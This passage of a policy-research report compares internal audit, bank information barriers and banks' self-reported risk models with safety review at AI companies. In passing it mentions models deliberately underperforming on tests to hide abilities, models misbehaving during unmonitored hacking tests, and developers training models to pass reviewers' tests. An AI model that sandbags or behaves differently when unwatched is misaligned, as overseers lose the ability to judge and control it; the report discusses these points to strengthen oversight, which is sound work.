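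The experiment shows that the audience changed the auditors' ratings, but not which ratings were more accurate. Auditors may exaggerate a risk when reporting to management because doing so has few consequences for them, and become more careful when the board is listening. They were also judging an invented case, with no jobs at stake. In a real company, they would presumably be more afraid of retaliation, but also more afraid of having kept quiet about a real fraud.

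A direct line to the board may not make an auditor more candid. An auditor who uses it also needs protection, starting with their pay. The company could also make it harder for the auditor to soften a message by sending the board the evidence along with the rating. At an AI company, that evidence could be the test scores, the thresholds staff set beforehand, and a list of failed tests.

### Pressure and promotion

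Many chief auditors report pressure to change their findings. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 of them in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), and 55% said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or modify an important finding. The survey doesn't show how often they complied or how often the findings were in fact mistaken. Auditors who had faced this pressure may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Even so, the respondents headed their units and had more protection than the auditors below them.

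Other auditors may hold back criticism without being pressured because they hope to become managers. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where promising employees spend a few years learning the business before moving into management. This attracts ambitious people and helps auditors better understand the work they audit. But Abbott and colleagues note that such auditors may hesitate to report a problem when they want to impress the executives responsible for it.

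The research mostly supports this worry. William Messier and his co-authors reported in 2011 that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground, and considered their internal auditors less objective, though not less competent. Margaret Christ and her co-authors found in 2015 that companies that rotated staff through internal audit had lower-quality financial reports. These studies have the same weakness as the others, since companies that rotate their auditors may differ from other companies in other ways. But the conflict of interest is clear, and AI companies would find it hard to avoid if they staffed internal audit with their own researchers.

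### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors could help AI companies by finding weaknesses in how they manage risk, giving the board more accurate information, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers.

Most of his examples of weaknesses concern tests of models. A company may not test for some abilities, so an auditor could examine how staff choose the tests and what other companies test for. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. An auditor could try to predict later results from early ones and learn from the errors how far to trust the tests. Staff who want to release a model may explain away a worrying score, which is harder to do with an auditor present. A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test to hide what it can do, which auditors with enough technical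 skill could investigate themselves.

Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Pausing development is extremely expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suspects they might go through the required steps without taking them seriously. An auditor could find out by attending meetings and interviewing participants, which an outsider who sees only the documents can't do.

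A board's non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett suggests that a chief risk officer should tell the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor should tell it how much to trust that assessment. He mentions the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors who reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information dismissed him and soon had to resign. He acknowledges that nobody can tell whether an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

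An internal auditor has an advantage as a contact for whistleblowers, being independent of management but still allowed to see secrets. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests could have taken their concern to an internal auditor, who could have told the board. However, internal auditors don't typically receive such reports, and the experiment on fraud ratings gives some reason to doubt that every auditor would pass them on without softening them.

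Schuett acknowledges that internal audit takes up senior researchers' time and can delay a release by weeks or months if the auditors find a serious flaw. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. The benefits also depend on who does the auditing, and few people know both AI and auditing. He also notes that a company may gain more from being seen to have an audit than from the auditors' findings. This risk grows if the first company to appoint internal auditors gets most of the good publicity.

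He also warns that if several reviewers work separately, a board can receive many reports and still misunderstand the situation, for example by believing that a safety framework works when the company has not implemented parts of it. This problem has become more pressing since he wrote, because AI companies now have outside testers, security auditors and their own safety teams, and will soon have the auditors they promised under the accord. Someone has to identify what none of them has checked, and that job usually goes to internal audit.

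He relies on reasoning and evidence from other industries because he found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function to study. He therefore does not want to rely on companies to create one voluntarily. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, while Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 and shelved it after companies questioned the costs. An AI company that lists its shares could satisfy such a rule with auditors who look only at its finances.

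### What the auditors would examine

Gomez and colleagues go on to the practical design. They distinguish three levels of audit, which need quite different skills:

| Level | A question the auditor might ask | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Who could do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Would this test reveal a dangerous ability? | Fast, as models and attacks on them change | AI safety specialists |
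| System | Do monitors run on every test, and does anyone respond to the alerts? | More slowly | Mostly security and IT auditors |
| Governance | Did the reviewers' objections reach the person who approved the release? | Slowest | Conventional internal auditors |

An audit of only the model, the systems or the governance will miss something. An auditor who studies only the model can't tell whether a thief could copy it. One who studies only the systems may learn that staff promptly detect attacks on the safeguards, but not how often those attacks succeed. Governance is the cheapest level to audit, but also the easiest to misjudge. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it had not repaired a known weakness in its software.

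Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with employees and hiring an outside firm. Employees know the company and can see confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the work is done and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a chief auditor employed by the company who plans the work and brings in specialists. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced unit in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

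Combining internal auditors with outside specialists is sensible for AI companies, but it gives the chief auditor a lot of influence, because he or she chooses the specialists and decides what they see. If management controls the chief auditor's pay, it may indirectly influence the specialists too.

At an AI company, the unrestricted access that the IIA expects could include the model's weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of theft through measures such as secure rooms, recorded sessions and access that expires. OpenAI similarly let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read two models' chains of thought for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company still refuses access to technical evidence, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what is missing. This rule is useful because a board that reads "limited assurance" can ask management why the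 assurance is limited.

The hardest choice is how often to audit. High-risk activities in other industries usually get an audit every year. But in 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI companies were releasing major models roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would fall between yearly audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues would keep yearly audits for governance and use more frequent ones where risks change quickly or after an incident.

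They also discuss continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time. This seems especially promising for simple questions. Before July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that it did not run on its hacking tests. A program that compared the list of running tests with the list of monitored tests would have found the gap on the first day, even if nobody suspected that the models would misbehave. Somebody would have to audit the program, but that is easier than noticing the gap by chance.

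### Who can judge a model without having built it

Auditors can do much of this work without training in machine learning, so the shortage of experts is less of a problem than it seems. The main failures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were that monitors were off, that staff restarted a test before anyone had explained the models' behaviour, and that a warning never reached the leaders in charge. A security auditor from a bank could have identified all three, given access to the records and enough time.

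There is a real shortage of people qualified to review the model itself. To judge whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability, or whether a model is hiding what it can do, a reviewer needs recent experience with similar models. Most people with that experience probably work, or recently worked, for the companies that build the models, though nobody seems to have counted them. Government institutes and outside evaluators such as METR employ some of them, but the companies can usually pay more.

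Schuett suggests using both auditors who learn about AI and AI specialists who learn to audit. Only the specialists could start on model-level work soon, but they bring the conflicts of interest described above. A researcher who joins internal audit for two years and then returns to research may have to ask for a job from someone whose work they have criticised. Much of the researcher's wealth may also be in the company's shares. The company could base the auditors' pay on something other than the share price and promise them a later job outside the teams they have audited, but the profession requires neither.

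The IIA's 12-month rule would help less at an AI company than it does elsewhere. An accountant who used to run payroll can audit the purchasing department the next day, because payroll and purchasing have little to do with each other. At an AI company, successive models share code, data and training methods. A researcher who improved a training method in 2025 could be free to audit a model trained with it in 2027, and would probably miss the same flaws again. But if the company excluded everyone who had contributed to any ancestor of the model, it might have nobody left who understood the model.

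Three or more AI companies could instead lend one another specialists in turn, as the IIA allows for its five-yearly assessments. Researchers from a rival would have the necessary skill and no stake in the launch date, and their blind spots would differ at least somewhat from those of the people who built the model. They would also see a competitor's secrets, so the companies would have to limit what information they could take back. Each company would also know that a company it criticised this year might review its own model the next.

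## Studies of information barriers in banks

If AI companies lent each other reviewers, they would have to stop the reviewers from passing secrets to their own employers. Banks have the same problem between departments. A loan officer may learn that a borrower is about to merge with a rival, and the bank's own traders could profit by trading on the news before it became public. To prevent this, banks use *information barriers*, which are rules and physical or technical separation that stop information or pressure from passing between parts of one firm.

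Information barriers in banks seem to have protected analysts from pressure fairly well. After American regulators separated stock analysts from the investment bankers who had pressed them for favourable ratings, the most obvious bias in the ratings disappeared, although the ratings also became less informative. The evidence is more mixed on whether barriers stop confidential information from spreading within a banking group. German banks appear to have traded on what their borrowers told them, but a later study found no sign that large currency dealers shared information with investment funds in the same group.

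### How a barrier works

The simplest measures are physical. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024), named after an older term for information barriers, describes separate entrances, soundproof and opaque partitions, and recording of employees' communications. Banks also restrict access to computer files, so that a trader can't open a loan officer's notes on a customer.

Compliance staff, who enforce the bank's rules, keep a *watch list* of companies about which someone at the bank has inside information. They check whether the bank's traders have started trading those companies' shares. Traders don't see the list, because a new name on it would be a hint. Compliance staff may later move a company to a *restricted list*, which traders and analysts can see. They are then barred from trading the company's shares or publishing research on it.

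Some contact across the barrier is unavoidable, for example when bankers need an analyst's knowledge of an industry. A compliance officer may then have to approve the conversation and sit in on it, which banks call chaperoning. The two sides also have separate managers, and neither side has a say in the other's pay.

Locked files and watch lists stop information from spreading, or at least stop people from using it. Giving analysts separate pay and managers stops bankers from pressuring them. A supervised meeting partly limits both information and pressure. Limiting what analysts know about a deal doesn't protect them from losing a bonus for annoying the bankers. They can know everything about the deal and still be free to criticise it if the bankers have no power over their careers.

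### The conflict between analysts and bankers

In the late 1990s, the large Wall Street firms employed both analysts, who told investors which shares to buy, and investment bankers, who earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. Companies preferred banks whose analysts recommended their stock. At one point, analysts at banks and brokers issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office.

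Investigators found that bankers evaluated analysts' performance and so influenced their pay. Bankers also influenced which companies analysts covered and implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients. Some analysts joined the sales presentations.

In April 2003, ten firms reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with federal and state regulators. They were Bear Stearns, Citigroup, Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Piper Jaffray and UBS. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners settled on much the same terms in 2004. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion, which included penalties, repaid profits and money for independent research. They neither admitted nor denied guilt, and regulators fined and disciplined only two analysts, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some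 Investors Short?*

The firms had to change how they worked as well:

- They had to separate the research and investment banking departments physically.
- They could not base analysts' pay on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of the analysts.
- Bankers lost their say in which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help to win banking business.
- Analysts and bankers could communicate only in specified circumstances.

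Most of these terms aimed to reduce pressure on analysts, but they left analysts and bankers in the same firm. John Coffee, a law professor, called the settlement an "uneasy compromise". An analyst's bonus could still depend on the firm's total profit, much of which might come from investment banking. Analysts and bankers could also meet outside the office. A consumer group told GAO that the only way to remove the conflict was to ban firms from doing both research and investment banking.

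The firms mostly complied. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, examined their compliance 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found problems in eight cases, most of them minor. But one firm told examiners that its block on electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for almost nine months.

### The settlement no longer binds the banks

A court removed some of the settlement's terms in 2010, mostly where industry-wide rules already covered the same conduct. In 2025, the banks asked to end the remaining terms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that brought the cases, agreed on 5 December (SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025)). The court has since approved the change, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*.

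FINRA's Rule 2241, which dates from 2015, now covers analysts at these banks and at more than 250 other firms. The rule keeps most of the protection against pressure on analysts. Bankers may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or review their draft reports, and firms may not pay analysts for contributing to investment banking. Firms must still have information barriers but can largely design their own.

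The main restriction the banks no longer face is the general ban on unsupervised contact between bankers and analysts. They had complained that it prevented a banker from asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or from listening silently while an analyst spoke with a company's management (Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025)). A ban that covers requests for dial-in details does seem too broad.

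Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected to the change and defended chaperoning in particular. He cited an analyst who had improperly sought business for his firm before a planned share offering in 2014. Cook, who runs FINRA, replied that this firm was not part of the settlement, and that analysts at several firms covered by it had done the same thing. His reply is good evidence that the settlement was not sufficient, but it doesn't show how often analysts would have misbehaved without it. Cook was also defending FINRA's own rule, which may become weaker. FINRA held a meeting in January 2026 on streamlining its research rules and was still collecting opinions late in the year.

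### Ratings before and after the reforms

The effect of the reforms is hard to measure because the stock market collapsed at about the same time. Between mid-2000 and June 2003, the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations fell from its extreme highs to 3:1. But the decline began almost two years before regulators approved the first new rules in May 2002. Analysts probably became gloomier because share prices were falling.

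*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared two groups of analysts. Affiliated analysts worked for a firm that had recently helped the company they were rating to sell shares, and unaffiliated analysts did not. The market fell for both groups, so a change in the gap between their ratings is better evidence about the conflict of interest than a change in the affiliated analysts' ratings alone.

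Suppose affiliated analysts cut their share of "buy" ratings from 70% to 45%, while unaffiliated analysts cut theirs from 60% to 45%. These numbers are invented. The affiliated group's ratings fell by 25 percentage points, but the other group's fell by 15 without the same conflict, so the reforms can take credit for about 10:

(70 − 45) − (60 − 45) = 10

Even this could be too low, because the new rules also applied to many unaffiliated analysts.

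The study's earlier period ran from November 2000 to August 2002, and the later one from September 2002 to December 2004. Before the reforms, affiliated analysts were more likely to issue a "buy" rating. Afterwards, affiliation no longer made a difference to "buy" ratings, but affiliated analysts were still more reluctant to issue negative ones.

Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall. "Buy" ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Many firms had also switched from five possible ratings to three, and a coarser scale would convey less even if the analysts knew just as much.

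A 2011 study by Guan, Lu and Wong, which GAO summarises, found that after the reforms, bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate compared with other analysts'. The barrier may have cut bank analysts off from useful information that the bankers had. Banks may also have spent less on research once it could no longer help them win deals. Another study found that forecasts had become less biased, so the evidence on forecasts is mixed.

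### What the bias cost investors

Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, found that between January 1996 and June 2003, the stocks that independent firms told investors to buy earned 3.1 basis points (0.031 percentage points) a day more than the banks' "buy" stocks, after adjustment for expected returns. Over about 250 trading days, this adds up to almost 8 percentage points a year.

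Yet the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations outperformed those of independent firms by 4 percentage points a year, according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*. A conflict of interest explains this better than a lack of skill, since worse analysts should have done worse on all their recommendations. Bank analysts presumably had strong reasons when they criticised a potential client, but might have issued a "buy" only because the bank wanted the company's business.

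The study ended two months after the settlement, so it can't show whether the settlement worked. It also compares firms that may have differed in other ways, such as which companies they covered.

In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) agreed that conflicts made recommendations too optimistic, but found that investors recognised this and discounted the advice. The size of the conflict was unrelated to a stock's performance in the year after an analyst revised a recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with a gap of 8 percentage points between two kinds of firm, though that gap can also reflect differences unrelated to conflicts.

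Investors could discount biased ratings because they knew who employed the analyst and could compare old ratings with later share prices. Customers of an AI company would find it much harder to discount a biased safety review, because they rarely see what an internal reviewer recommended and a model that causes no disaster may still have been unsafe.

Some of the conflict may also have moved to "top picks", a label many analysts have given their favourite stocks since the settlement. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that top picks are more likely than other stocks to be those of investment banking clients. They were better investments on average than ordinary "buy" recommendations, but the bad ones were more likely to have been chosen for strategic reasons.

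### Do secrets get through?

Several studies suggest that information crosses barriers when someone can profit from it. According to *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023), Massa and Rehman reported in 2008 that mutual funds traded profitably in the shares of companies that had borrowed from a bank in the same group as the fund.

In *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, Ivashina and Sun (2011) studied investors who held both loans and shares. When a company renegotiates a loan, it gives its lenders private information. Investors who took part in a renegotiation and later traded the company's shares outperformed both other managers and their own other trades by about 5.4% a year. Not all of this is evidence about barriers, because some of these investors may have had no barrier between lending and share trading.

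By contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little sign of such trading. They used each broker's trade records to check whether an investment bank's clients made suspiciously well-timed trades in companies that the bank was advising, financing or helping to sell shares. They concluded that large investors are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others can trace.

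Griffin and colleagues also argued that the less detailed data used in much of the earlier research could mislead. Those data were lists of what each investor owned at the end of a quarter. Suppose a company announces a takeover on 15 May, and a fund owned none of its shares on 31 March and 100,000 on 30 June. The lists can't show whether the fund bought in April, when only insiders knew about the takeover, or in June, when everyone did. If the fund bought in April and sold in late May, the trade wouldn't appear in the lists.

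### German banks and their borrowers

Haselmann and colleagues combined Germany's official register of loans with records of every share trade that 47 banks made on their own account, and examined the trades around 39,994 corporate events between 2012 and 2017. They called a bank a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least 25% of the company's loans.

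European law lets a bank trade a borrower's shares even when its loan officers have inside information, provided effective barriers keep that information from the traders. If the barriers work, a bank should trade no better in its borrowers' shares than in other companies' shares.

The differences were clearest before unscheduled news, such as profit warnings, which even an expert would struggle to predict. In the two weeks before unscheduled good news, relationship banks bought more of the borrower's shares than other banks did. The average difference was small, at 0.2 basis points of all the borrower's shares, or 2,000 shares in a company with 100 million.

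A better measure is how often a bank traded in the right direction both before and after the news, for example by buying before good news and selling afterwards. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time (½ × ½), and the banks as a whole did so 25.7% of the time. Relationship banks were 6.2 percentage points more likely to do so when unscheduled news moved the share price by more than 2%. They made roughly €400,000 more per quarter from each borrower's shares than from other shares.

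Haselmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether banks trade their borrowers' shares better because they understand those companies better, rather than because information leaks. Expertise should have outlasted the loan, but the advantage disappeared once the lending relationship ended. The second test used events, such as mergers, that involved both a borrower and a company the bank did not lend to. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction around the joint event, but showed no such skill around that company's other news. Expertise does not easily explain this pattern.

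The banks also seem to have hidden what they were doing. They built profitable positions through many small trades, and their advantage disappeared for news that moved prices by more than 10%, the kind of news regulators would be most likely to investigate.

But some of the leakage may have come from the banks' risk managers, whom European rules require to see both sides of the barrier between lending and trading. If they learn that a borrower is about to announce good news, they can't tell the traders, but they may have to lower the limit on how much the traders can bet against that borrower, and an alert trader might guess why. The banks tended to close losing bets on their borrowers before the news came out, though Haselmann and colleagues acknowledge that direct conversations would have the same effect.

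### Currency dealers that seem to have kept their secrets

Lee and colleagues studied 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. The banking groups in the study owned both currency dealers and investment funds. Barriers separated the dealers from the funds, but not the funds from each other, so the researchers could compare affiliates with and without a barrier between them.

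The researchers assumed that an exceptionally large trade meant the trader knew something valuable. If a dealer shared this information with a fund in its group, they expected the fund to trade more than usual on the same day. They compared each fund's response with that of funds unconnected to the dealer, using standard deviations of daily trading volume.

| Possible flow of information | Extra trading on the day |
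|---|---|
| From a dealer to a fund in its own group, with a barrier | None detected |
| From a dealer to an outside fund that often trades with it | 0.76 standard deviations |
| Between funds in one group that use different dealers, without a barrier | 1.80 standard deviations |
| Between funds in one group that share a dealer, without a barrier | 3.15 standard deviations |

The last two rows suggest that the groups would share information if they could, so the barrier probably explains the missing response in the first row. But the first result is imprecise. Lee and colleagues could only rule out an increase above 0.53 standard deviations, so they could have missed a response more than half the size of the one in the second row. They tested the other direction, from funds to dealers, more precisely and also found no response.

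### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from whose trades they examined. Griffin and colleagues looked mainly at trades by banks' clients, while Haselmann and colleagues looked at the banks' own trades. A bank that profits from a secret has little reason to share it with a client, so both results could be right. The studies also agree in one respect, since the German banks' many small trades look like an attempt to avoid leaving the traces that Griffin and colleagues searched for.

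The two more recent studies cover different barriers and different periods. A loan officer routinely receives secrets about a company that can stay valuable for weeks, whereas private information about a currency usually loses its value within days. Lee and colleagues also note that the German data end in 2017, when American regulators were still phasing in the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Today, the SEC can fine a bank for a weak barrier without proving that anyone misused information. The Israeli data aren't enough to separate the effect of these rules from that of the other differences, but the threat of a fine probably helps, because a company loses money by enforcing a barrier that no outsider checks.

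### Which parts would help an AI company

The barrier between lending and trading would be a bad template for safety review. It is meant to keep traders from learning about the bank's loans, but a safety reviewer should know as much as possible about the model, including failed tests and how the company trained it. METR corrected an error in Anthropic's 2025 risk assessment by asking for details about training. A reviewer behind such a barrier would depend on whatever developers chose to share, and would still feel pressure if an executive who wanted to launch the model controlled the reviewer's bonus.

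The barrier between analysts and bankers is a better model for safety review because most of its rules target pressure on analysts. Analysts could be independent while still working for the same firm, and the main bias in favour of clients disappeared. But their forecasts became less accurate, which suggests that rules against pressure can cut off information if they stop people from talking to each other.

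An AI company could keep product and research leaders out of decisions about reviewers' bonuses, as banks keep bankers out of decisions about analysts' bonuses. It would also have to deal with shares, which tie a reviewer's wealth to the next launch. A large bank has many sources of profit, so losing one deal hardly affects an analyst's bonus. Most AI companies depend much more on their next model, so a reviewer who owns shares is probably more tempted than the analysts were.

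The manager who supervises the reviewers should not also be responsible for finishing or selling the model. This wouldn't remove all the pressure, since analysts had separate managers after 2003 and were still reluctant to criticise their firms' clients. An analyst can stay out of trouble by giving a neutral rating, but an AI company could make it harder for reviewers to be similarly noncommittal by requiring them to state, before each release, whether the evidence is good enough.

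Reviewers should be able to ask developers technical questions without supervision. Supervision is needed when someone asks a reviewer to soften a finding or hurry a recommendation. A third person could attend these conversations, or the company could keep a record of them for internal auditors to sample. Limiting supervision to these conversations would avoid much of the cost that banks complained about.

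A one-way information barrier would help. Reviewers should see everything the developers have, but developers should not see the exact questions in the reviewers' tests, because they could train the model to pass them. The European Code of Practice already protects outside evaluators' questions in this way. Developers would still need enough detail about failures to fix them, and a determined team could learn something about the test from each report, much as a trader might learn from a change in limits.

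| Measure in a bank | Mainly stops | Use for an AI safety reviewer | In OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offices and locked files | Information | Harmful, except to protect test questions | Doesn't apply |
| Pay that bankers can't influence | Pressure | High, if it also covers shares | Not stated |
| Managers outside investment banking | Pressure | High | Only in part |
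| Supervised contact | Both | High for discussions of findings, low for technical questions | Apparently not |

Both companies may have unpublished internal rules on pay or contact. On reporting lines, OpenAI lets its chief executive or a delegate appoint the Safety Advisory Group, which is like letting a bank's head of investment banking choose the analysts.

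## Studies of banks that measure their own risk for regulators

Large banks estimate how risky their own loans and trades are, and regulators rely on these estimates to help determine how much capital the law requires each bank to hold. Capital here means money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains from a low estimate, much as an AI company gains from a finding that its model is safe enough to sell.

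Researchers have compared banks' own risk estimates with later losses and with other banks' estimates for the same loans. On average, banks reported less risk where a low estimate let them hold less capital, and the bias was larger at banks that were short of capital. This happened even though supervisors had approved the models and the banks had to validate them regularly.

### How a low estimate saves capital

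Under the first international agreement on bank capital, reached in Basel in 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A loan to a solid manufacturer needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, so a bank could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to the weaker firm. The next agreement, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks either keep the fixed requirements or use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year.

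*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the conditions German banks had to meet to measure their own risk for regulators. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor had to approve the model. The bank then had to validate the model every year and correct it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. Many banks have more than 100 such models.

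The calculation for a loan is simple once the bank has its estimate:

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

The risk weight is a percentage that rises with the estimated chance of default. For an unsecured loan of €100 million, if the bank puts the chance of default at 0.49%, the risk weight is about 73% and the bank needs €5.8 million of capital. If it puts the chance at 0.38%, the risk weight is about 65% and the bank needs €5.2 million. Lowering the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point therefore reduces the required capital by roughly €600,000. The loan's outcome will hardly ever show which estimate was better, because the borrower will almost certainly repay in either case.

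### What American supervisors asked of validators

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on all the models a bank relies on, not only those used to set capital requirements. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

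Under SR 11-7, validators were supposed to judge whether a model's theory and data were sound, monitor whether it kept working, and compare its predictions with what happened (backtesting). In general, validators were supposed to be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result, but developers could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The agencies wanted examiners to judge independence by what validators did and achieved, not only by whom they reported to.

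This idea requires more than independence, since a fully independent reviewer may lack the skill to find a flaw or the standing to make anyone fix it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably has the skill, but its influence depends on the executive who receives its advice.

In a 2024 survey by the RMA, an association of risk managers in banking, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 staff validating models and said they needed 18 more. Most model developers worked in the business lines, while validation teams usually reported to the chief risk officer or another senior risk manager.

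On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should adapt their checks to their size, their complexity and the risks of their models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance appears to retain effective challenge, since RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the main elements.

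The bigger change may be that banks face less pressure to follow the guidance. The FDIC said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). SR 11-7 wasn't law either, but examiners criticised banks that fell short of it, and validators could cite that threat when they disagreed with a business line. The guidance doesn't change the conditions for using a model to set capital requirements, which are in separate, binding rules.

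The new guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. An AI company that wants to copy the banks' system will therefore have to work out for itself how effective challenge applies to its own models.

### One borrower, two estimates

Behn and colleagues studied German banks under conditions close to an experiment. Of 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. For several years, an adopting bank's estimates therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others, and the bank reported estimates for both.

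| Average for corporate loans, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The two groups of loans may have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, but the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower, which reduced those requirements by 12.5 to 17.5%.

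If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, or 76% more. Most of the shortfall came from the borrowers that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted.

The problem was mostly in new loans. Estimates fell short by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers, which a supervisor could easily have noticed. One possible reason for the low estimates on new loans is that staff stopped including bad news that is hard to express as a number, such as doubts about a firm's managers. The same thing could happen at an AI company, without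 anyone falsifying a test score, if testers stopped writing down worries that no test had confirmed.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than they reported. However, Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. If several banks estimate a firm's risk honestly, and the most optimistic one makes the best offer and wins the business, the estimates in the data will be too low even though nobody meant to mislead the supervisor. However, this explanation fits poorly with the higher interest rates.

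Overly rigid models are unlikely to be the main reason that reported risk diverged from actual losses. They could have contributed, because loan officers who often overruled an approved model would attract the supervisor's attention, whereas they could change interest rates freely. But of the two versions of the model-based approach, the one that gave banks more discretion had the larger divergence.

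Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too. Supervisors had approved every model in the study but missed the pattern. They had hundreds of models to check, examined them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates.

### Fifteen banks and the loans they shared

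In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 with the median among the banks that held the same loan. One bank's estimates of the chance of default were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

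Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability of default. If a bank's capital ratio was 1 percentage point lower, its estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. The median estimate was 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty could differ by a percentage point.

This comparison can't show which banks were right, since a bank below the median might have the best estimate. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements, though they had good reason to develop models that would favour them later. The German evidence is stronger because it compares estimates with actual defaults.

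Plosser and Santos considered whether banks with little capital made more optimistic risk estimates because they were more relaxed about risk or more selective about which loans they joined. The link between low capital and optimistic estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, and when they accounted for how many of the available loans it joined. The link was also stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to contradict an optimistic estimate.

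Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, give more weight to innocent explanations for the differences between banks' estimates. They studied 659 shared loans at nine large American banks and found that only a few banks gave consistently high or low estimates of the chance of default. The banks differed much more on how much of a loan they expected to lose after a default. For identical loans, the bank with the highest loss estimates would have needed twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest.

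Two honest banks can estimate different losses on the same loan, because a bank that is good at recovering money from failed borrowers will lose less. Banks with lower loss estimates also tended to hold larger shares of the loans, which suggests that they believed their estimates.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. In Plosser and Santos's data, banks' capital was related to their estimates of default, which should not depend on who is lending. It was unrelated to their loss estimates, where differences between banks are easiest to explain innocently.

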